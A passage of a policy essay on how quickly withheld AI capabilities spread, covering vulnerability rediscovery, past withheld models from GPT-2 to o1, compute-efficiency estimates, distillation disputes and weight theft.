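AI should raise these rates. Ozment attributes rediscovery partly to people using similar tools, and partly to newly recognised kinds of flaw, which send everyone looking for examples. A widely available model can contribute in both ways. It can also help people find more flaws. Someone who finds a random tenth of the flaws in a program has a one in ten chance of finding any particular one. If a model lets them find a random half, that chance rises to one in two. Two people using the same model may still find different flaws, because its findings can vary between runs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD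 took a thousand runs, so someone who tried only a few might miss what it found, but they would need only money to run more.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was well hidden only from people using the old search methods. When a better method becomes available, p rises for every flaw it can find, including those that have gone undiscovered for decades. If the new method is a model that anyone can download, p rises for everyone at about the same time.

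### Two laboratories and the same discovery

Rediscovery also affects scientific results, as it did in theoretical computer science in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic had one too, and its account, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates the central idea to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it without human help.

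Neither company had much reason to hide this result. But if Anthropic had tried to keep it secret, the result would have stayed exclusive for ten days at most. One coincidence doesn't show how often laboratories make the same discovery at about the same time, especially since both had reason to try their models on famous problems and outsiders can't count unpublished results that only one laboratory has found. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a leading laboratory's discovery will stay exclusive for years, as a typical software flaw did in 2017.

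The second case involves a result that attackers would want. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, describes mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before publishing, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

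Keeping the methods secret can help here because a remedy already exists, and organisations can move to the newer standards without knowing how the attack on the old ones works. In Swire's terms, publishing the methods now would help attackers a lot, while most defenders would gain little beyond what they already know from the warning. Cryptographers would gain more, because they could check whether the newer standards are unaffected. For now, they have to rely on the companies and the governments they have informed.

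The announcement also gives rivals information. Ablon and Bogart report that experienced exploit developers can find a bug from just a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code. The companies gave a much vaguer hint, but other information has narrowed the search. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use, and the Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance. Such reassurances help the public, but they also help rivals rule out places to look. Staying silent would have avoided this, but few organisations would then have had a reason to hurry.

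How long the secret will last depends on how many others are looking. Suppose, for illustration, that four other laboratories each had a 50% chance of finding the same weaknesses within a year. The chance that none of them had succeeded after six months would be (1 − 0.5)^(4 × 0.5), or 25%. A laboratory that succeeded might also keep quiet, which would leave the public no worse off. Rescorla's p covers only the finders who would use what they found. For a weakness in widely used cryptography, these would include intelligence agencies, which seldom announce what they find.

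If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not just digital signatures, anyone who has recorded old messages may be able to read them once the method gets out, and switching standards now will not protect those messages. For everything else, withholding the methods helps as long as organisations are using the time to switch. If a company does nothing until 2028, the delay will only have postponed its exposure by about a year.

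### When there is no patch

Disclosing software flaws works as well as it does because a vendor can usually write a patch. AI researchers borrowed the vocabulary of software disclosure in 2019, when OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that borrowing this vocabulary can mislead, because disclosing software flaws often favours defenders and publishing AI research may not.

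Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication. If attackers already have it or will soon discover it, publication adds little to their abilities and may still help defenders. Hobbs and Dodd made this argument about lock-picking, and rediscovery rates are one way to test it. The answer can differ between attackers, as it does for a rival laboratory and a small criminal group.

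Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. A paper describing a training method is of little use to someone without the skill and machines to apply it. Finished weights require less skill, and a public service that answers questions in plain English requires less still. So publishing a method and releasing a model can have very different effects even when both concern the same capability. In software, the gap between learning about a flaw and being able to use it is usually smaller, because a clear description can give a competent attacker most of what an exploit requires. The private group in the RAND study typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

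AI research differs most from software in how much defenders can do with what researchers find. When a researcher reports a flaw in a browser, one company can write a fix and send it to every user, but no patch can stop readers from believing convincing fake text. People can learn to be more suspicious, and platforms can try to detect fakes, but these defences are slow and partial.

Mythos Preview fits the software analogy better than GPT-2 did. The model's general capability can't be patched, but the harm that worried Anthropic comes through flaws in particular programs, and most of those programs have someone who can fix them. Giving the model to these people first resembles telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. The analogy is weaker for abandoned software and for devices that nobody can update. There is also no single fix that would make the model safe to release to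 everyone, because software companies keep writing new code and better models keep finding more flaws in old code.

When no fix exists, publication is less attractive because it helps attackers and gives defenders little they can act on. But delay is also less valuable, because defenders are hardly better prepared when the secret comes out. A developer that withholds such a capability may still prevent harm in the meantime, and the benefit grows with every month that others fail to reproduce it.

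## What happened to earlier models that were withheld?

Other developers had withheld models before Anthropic did. In five well-known cases between 2019 and 2025, outsiders obtained the same model or a comparable one between a week and two years later. The developers' motives were mixed, and the misuse that followed was often not the kind people had feared most.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, and on familiar subjects about half its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

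OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) raised the concern that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

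*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that many academics complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get media attention. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let four research groups study the larger versions.

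By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had released a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience building language models, published theirs. As they and their colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2*, they adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000. On most test texts, their model predicted words about as well as the original. They argued that withholding the model was pointless because so many people could do the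 same, and that such models were also the best tools for detecting generated text.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the release of GPT-2, describes how the company looked for misuse by watching forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by May and which it attributed to press coverage. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no sign of anyone writing code to carry out their ideas. It could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

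GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of it on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But the last step of the release, the full model, seemed to add little danger. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already available. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI was judging marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

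No strong defence emerged in the nine months. OpenAI built a detector that recognised GPT-2's writing about 95% of the time, which it considered too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine.

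Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid release strategy because motivated people could replicate the results. The cost and trouble of training GPT-2 had protected it more than secrecy had, and at $50,000, the cost was a low barrier.

### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In June it began offering the model to approved customers as a hosted service. OpenAI (2020) said it did not release the weights because selling access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and a hosted service would let the company respond to misuse.

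Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities, compares GPT-3 with eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3, but did not publish a paper on it for another year. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count. Its average accuracy on 14 tests was about 2% lower than GPT-3's.

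Meta gave the full OPT-175B only to researchers who applied. By July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model from a research collaboration called BigScience. But in November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The delay in matching GPT-3 was about two years or more than two and a half, depending on how good the copy had to be and who needed access to it.

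Copying GPT-3 was much cheaper than creating it. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million in compute, and Meta about $1.7 million for its copy. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million. Meta had newer processors, and OpenAI's paper had already disclosed the training settings. The work was still difficult. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports training on 992 processors and restarting by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures.

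Cottier concludes that the cost of compute slowed replication of GPT-3 most, followed by the shortage of people with the right experience. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when he wrote. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with academics or a government.

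Google and DeepMind already had the machines, data and engineers, but in Cottier's view they didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI's publication showed them. He estimates that without the relevant papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up replication more than any other single factor, including donated compute and free training software.

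Publicity about Mythos Preview may have helped Anthropic's rivals in the same way. They probably learned less from it than Google did from GPT-3, because by 2026 every major laboratory was already trying to build better coding models.

Running a finished model was far cheaper than training one. Cottier estimated that someone with the weights of BLOOM could generate 150 million words a day for about $240 in compute, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service. He thought hundreds or thousands of people had the skill and money to run such a model independently, whereas only a handful of organisations had built one.

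Cottier warns that he generalised from a few language models and that some of his estimates span a factor of ten. All the developers he studied had published how they trained their models. He expected leading developers to become more secretive, which should make their models harder to copy.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had limited the length of answers to prevent long fake articles, but a pilot study found that these limits had little effect on rule-breaking. Spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies were more common than the company had expected.

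OpenAI could learn this, and change its rules, because the model ran on machines it controlled. In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had also worked with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using two later models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run their own copies. But monitoring a hosted service doesn't catch everyone. Spammers used another OpenAI model to write unique messages promoting dubious search-ranking services, and OODA Loop notes that this went unnoticed for four months.

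### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI began showing DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. It blocked requests that seemed to break its rules and asked early users not to share realistic images of faces. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the system flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images as possible violations, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That is fewer than two confirmed violations in every 10,000 images. OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list and opened a wider test in July.

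Stable Diffusion, a downloadable alternative, arrived in August. Stability AI and its partners had built it on published research, including ideas from DALL-E 2 itself. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes about a month of training on a cluster of 4,000 processors. The model could run on an ordinary gaming computer with a good graphics card.

Stability AI had also planned to release Stable Diffusion gradually. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that the company let people try a hosted version and gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. But the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company released them to everyone on 22 August.

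The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that users of the forum 4chan were making pornographic fakes of celebrities with Stable Diffusion before its official release. Reddit soon banned several groups that shared such pictures, according to the OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022). Stable Diffusion lacked the filters on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 that were meant to prevent much of this.

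Stability AI restricted the next version more tightly that November. Fortune (2022) reported that the chief executive told users the company had to block either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both would be disastrous. The change did not affect copies of the first version that people already had.

The low rate of violations on DALL-E 2 doesn't prove that the restrictions prevented abuse, because OpenAI had picked the early users, who may have been unusually well behaved. But people who wanted to make these images clearly preferred a model that nobody could monitor. Of the five cases, this one gives the best reason to think restricting a model can prevent harm, and that the protection can end as soon as someone else releases a similar model.

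### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use, partly to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted the weights online.

Sharing weights with many people makes a leak hard to avoid even if nearly all of them are careful. If 1,000 people each have a one in a thousand chance of passing on their copy, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, widely available for download.

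The leaks of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion are poor evidence of how long Mythos Preview could have stayed exclusive, because Anthropic's partners never received its weights and so could not leak them.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Paying customers could use it, but OpenAI kept the weights and training details secret. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead over competitors.

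The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version. It also released a paper explaining how it had trained R1. The model came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used distillation, training on the outputs of another company's models.

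OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that month that DeepSeek had reduced his company's lead, according to Fortune (2025). The case shows how quickly a rival can overcome commercial secrecy, but it is little evidence of whether restricting access prevents misuse, because criminals could already pay to use o1.

### How the cases compare

| Withheld model | Delay before outsiders had the weights of this or a comparable model | Source of the weights | Estimated compute cost | Known misuse |
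|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 6 months | Two students at Brown | $50,000 | Little found by November 2019 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 23 months, for approved researchers | Meta | $6 million, including experiments | Medical spam and racist role-play on OpenAI's own service |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | 4 months | Stability AI and partners | A month on a 4,000-processor cluster | Pornographic fakes of real people, made with Stable Diffusion |
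| LLaMA, February 2023 | 1 week | A leak | None | Hard to measure, because Meta could not monitor the copies |
| o1, September 2024 | 4 months | DeepSeek | $5.6 million for the final training of V3 | No useful comparison, because o1 was already on sale |

In each of these cases, outsiders got a comparable model, which supports the critics' prediction that withheld capabilities spread. But these cases are famous partly because someone caught up. A full list of models that companies kept private would probably include some that nobody tried to copy.

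Cost alone doesn't explain the delays. Meta and DeepSeek spent similar amounts on the parts of the work included in the table, yet Meta took almost six times as long. By 2025, more companies had large clusters and experienced staff, and they were watching OpenAI for ideas to copy. GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview's hacking ability after about four months, a delay much closer to those for DALL-E 2 and o1 than to the one for GPT-3.

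### Do past false alarms discredit later warnings?

Some people dismiss the warnings about Mythos Preview because they have heard similar ones before. Interconnects points out that people called open-weight models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Both waves of alarm, it says, "came and went". Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview.

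Clark has become more cautious about such warnings. Looking back on GPT-2 in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, he wrote that it is hard to predict how severe a future risk will be, and dangerous to use imagined risks to justify present policies. He was particularly worried about giving governments powers that they would not give back.

It is debatable whether GPT-2 was a false alarm. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* argues that the flood of low-quality AI content has confirmed OpenAI's fears about fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described romance scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also banned accounts involved in a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and others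 whose owners posed as law firms and US officials.

Seven years after GPT-2, these people used much better models through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI had correctly identified several kinds of misuse but wrongly thought GPT-2 might be good enough to enable them on a large scale. Holding it back for nine months could not have prevented scams that depended on its successors.

A warning can also look false because the precautions worked. That probably doesn't explain GPT-2, since the alarm faded even though anyone could download the full model from November 2019. It is more plausible for GPT-3, because OpenAI could block abusive customers, and nobody knows what they would have done with the weights.

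A poor record of earlier warnings should make people more sceptical of a new one, but it can't settle whether the new one is right. Suppose only one in five earlier warnings was correct, so the odds that a new one is correct start at 1 to 4. If the new model then passes a test that dangerous models pass ten times as often as harmless ones, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. Even without the test, restricting the model would be worthwhile if, in the dangerous case, it prevented more than five times as much harm as the restriction itself caused.

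The evidence about Mythos Preview was stronger than the evidence about GPT-2. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs, then guessed how propagandists might use them. Anthropic had counted Mythos Preview's working exploits, and British government testers had confirmed that it was better at simulated attacks than its predecessors. Interconnects criticizes the alarm over open-weight models but considers the threat to computer systems far more tangible than the fears about GPT-4.

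Anthropic still had to guess how many attackers would use such a model and how much damage they would do. Predictions about disinformation went wrong partly because propagandists needed more than easily produced text: they also had to get it in front of readers and make them trust it. Attackers face other obstacles too, such as finding a worthwhile target and making money from a break-in, and a model that writes exploits may not remove them.

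A developer can make its warnings easier to judge by saying what misuse it expects, from whom and by when. OpenAI partly did this in 2019. It listed the misuse it feared from GPT-2, promised to discuss its decision to withhold the model again in six months, and then reported that it had found little evidence of that misuse.

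## How can an outsider reproduce a withheld capability?

Outsiders caught up with GPT-3 and o1 by training their own models, and got LLaMA through a leak. They can also reproduce a withheld capability by copying the developer's methods, training a model on another model's answers, or giving a weaker model better tools and more computing time. Restricting access blocks some of these routes but hardly affects others.

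### Training a comparable model

An outsider can train their own model without the original developer's help. The main obstacle is cost, which keeps falling. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because equally fast chips became cheaper and researchers found methods that needed less computing.

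Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. This benefit is most visible for the developer with the largest budget, who can reach levels of performance nobody has reached before.

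Suppose a large laboratory, a medium-sized company and a lone researcher each keep their yearly spending constant while training gets cheaper. The laboratory, which has the largest budget, is the first to train a model that can write exploits. Later the company can afford to train one, and eventually the researcher can too. By then the laboratory has a much better model.

The laboratory's continuing lead is only partly reassuring. An attacker needs only a model good enough to break into software that people still use. A defender with a better model may find the flaws first, but the software stays vulnerable until someone fixes them. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. If a model can already find nearly every flaw in a program, a better one has little left to find, and weaker models catch up.

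The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and kept some of their methods private, which widens their lead. Outsiders also don't need to train a model themselves once somebody publishes the weights of one that has the capability.

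### How fast the requirement falls

A simple formula shows how long a follower has to wait. Let C0 be the compute needed to reach some capability today, and let g be the factor by which better methods reduce that requirement each year. After t years, the requirement is

C(t) = C0 / g^t.

If a capability needs 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will need 10^25 operations after t = log 10 / log g years. That is about 25 months if g is 3 and about 15 months if g is 6.

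| Yearly improvement (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 15 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 12 months | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 50 | 7 months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls sixfold each year (g = 6), it falls only about 2.4-fold in six months. A rival with 40% or more of the leader's compute would then have enough, but one with 1% would have to wait about 31 months, or 50 months if g is 3.

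The 100,000 processors in the earlier comparison with a 128-bit key could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A follower with 1,000 of them would need almost eight years. If it waited six months for better methods, the run would still take more than three years. Cheaper chips help somewhat. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Including this, the cost would fall by a factor of 2.9 over six months instead of 2.4.

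When a much poorer follower catches up within a few months, efficiency alone can't explain it. The follower may have started long before the leader's announcement, or may also have taken one of the other routes.

### How well anyone knows the rate

The threefold figure comes from older research on language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes this research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

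Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They first had to deal with the fact that tests of AI models go out of date, so that old and new models have seldom taken the same ones. They used 38 tests that overlapped enough to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

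where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures how good the methods are. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differed in size but not in method. The yearly saving in compute is e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

The weak point in this calculation is k, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year. Of three Llama generations, two gave values of 4 and 5, but the third gave 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range for k is from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

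That last assumption is doubtful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that do little for small models and much more for large ones. In its made-up example, one method saves a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and three quarters in a run of 10^25. The estimates therefore overstate how much a follower with a small cluster would gain from such methods.

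Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a current guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and cautions that the guess could easily change. It also suggests that much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data. If so, a follower can't get the whole of g just by waiting, because it also has to buy or make comparable data.

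*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher rate for followers, estimating that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls about sixtyfold a year. One reader objected that the figure depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. It is easy to match such a model with less compute, but harder to match an efficient one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those are the models that matter most here. Even at the sixtyfold rate, six months would reduce the compute needed less than eightfold.

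In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showing how well the company's successive models had learned to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had taken under 10^26 operations to train, which he attributed to rapid progress in algorithms. Outsiders had generally assumed that training these models took more operations.

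This doesn't show how much compute Mythos Preview took. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable model. At g = 6, a follower would need about seven months to make up the difference between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26. But models not far behind Mythos evidently took less, so more organisations can afford to build them than people had thought.

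### Learning from other people's methods

A follower can move faster than the formula allows if it learns the leader's methods early. For a long time, it could learn them from what the leader published. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They think better methods now reach competitors mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies.

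Developers of open-weight models have disclosed much more about their methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) traces the methods behind five models from Meta and DeepSeek, chosen partly because the companies had explained their training in detail. Each generation reused methods from the one before, and competitors could read the published descriptions. So a newcomer can start from a well-documented training recipe that is one or two generations old and has to work out only the latest improvements.

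Those improvements are hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The valuable ones tend to be short and widely applicable, which also makes them easy to pass on. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways these insights could get out, and the experts they consulted thought adversaries of every skill level could feasibly obtain them from human sources. A researcher may reveal one by accident at a conference or over dinner.

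Their main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people know all of it. Anthropic also seems to guard its methods from the organisations that check its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluation group, had found most informative. The stated purpose was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This kind of obscurity protects a commercial and strategic lead, but it does not stop a competitor from having the same idea.

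### What an announcement gives away

An announcement can help a competitor even if it contains no technical details, because it shows that the goal is reachable. Suppose a laboratory is considering a training run that would cost $100 million and bring in $300 million if it worked. If the laboratory puts the chance of success at 20%, the expected revenue is $60 million, and a sensible manager would turn the run down. Then a rival announces that it has achieved the same goal, without saying how. If the laboratory raises its estimate to 80%, the expected revenue becomes $240 million, and the run looks like a good investment.

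Google and DeepMind already had the means to build a model like GPT-3, but they probably learned how useful one would be only when GPT-3 appeared. The most helpful disclosure about Mythos Preview for competitors may have been that Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. A lab that knew this could skip the search for a special method and keep improving its coding model. Developers with smaller clusters can also learn from Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations that they are closer to the frontier than they had thought.

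A developer that withholds a model can't easily avoid helping outsiders reproduce its capabilities. Anthropic had to tell defenders why they should hurry and tell dozens of partner organisations what the model could do. The test scores it published also gave competitors a target to measure themselves against.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, then trains the student until its answers resemble the teacher's. A strong teacher can supply thousands of complete, correct solutions to hard programming problems, which are rare in ordinary internet text. The student's developer can request solutions on the subjects where the student is weak, and these can include the intermediate steps if the teacher's developer doesn't hide them.

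Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. At g = 6, ordinary progress would take almost two years to reduce compute as much. DistilBERT was a small model with a narrow range of uses, so a modern student would probably not do as well. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher, so a follower who distils can beat their sixfold rate.

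Distillation requires a teacher model that is already better than the student. It can bring the student close to a frontier model, but distillation alone gives the student no reliable way to surpass its teacher. It also requires the ability to query the teacher, so restricted access clearly works against distillation of the withheld model. While Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, a competitor without an approved account could not collect its answers. The competitor could still collect answers from the Claude models on public sale, which were weaker but had many of the same skills in coding and reasoning.

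#### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale by training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that in the same month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

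In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign, in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic later said the campaign involved over 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* in The Jerusalem Post. In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar charge against Moonshot.

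Alibaba did not respond to Chen and Zhang of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but the Chinese government replied to the US agencies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard.

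The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is about false accounts and breaches of its terms. Whether that complaint is fair does not affect how fast the capability spreads.

#### How much distillation explains

The published figures give the number of exchanges but not how much the student models learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

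If each exchange produced 1,000 words, the first three laboratories collected roughly 16 billion words and Alibaba 151 billion. Large models learn to predict text from trillions of words in the first stage of their training, so Claude's answers could not have replaced that stage, and the follower still had to pay for it. The answers would have been more useful in the second stage, when developers teach the model to solve problems and carry out tasks, because a moderate number of excellent examples can make a big difference there.

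ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a partial comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. If the report is accurate, the company's leaders believed that distillation saves time. Their belief doesn't show how much time it saves, however, and ByteDance differs from the accused laboratories in many other ways.

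Epoch AI thinks ordinary improvements in method make it less mysterious that DeepSeek came close to o1 so quickly, especially if DeepSeek also distilled a lot. Just Security puts more weight on distillation and concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. These views are compatible. Nobody can say whether distillation saved the laboratories two weeks or six months without knowing what they would have achieved on their own.

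### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole capability at once without paying for training. Pilz and colleagues expect sophisticated groups, including competitors and governments, to try to steal them. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of protection for weights, each matched to a level of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights.

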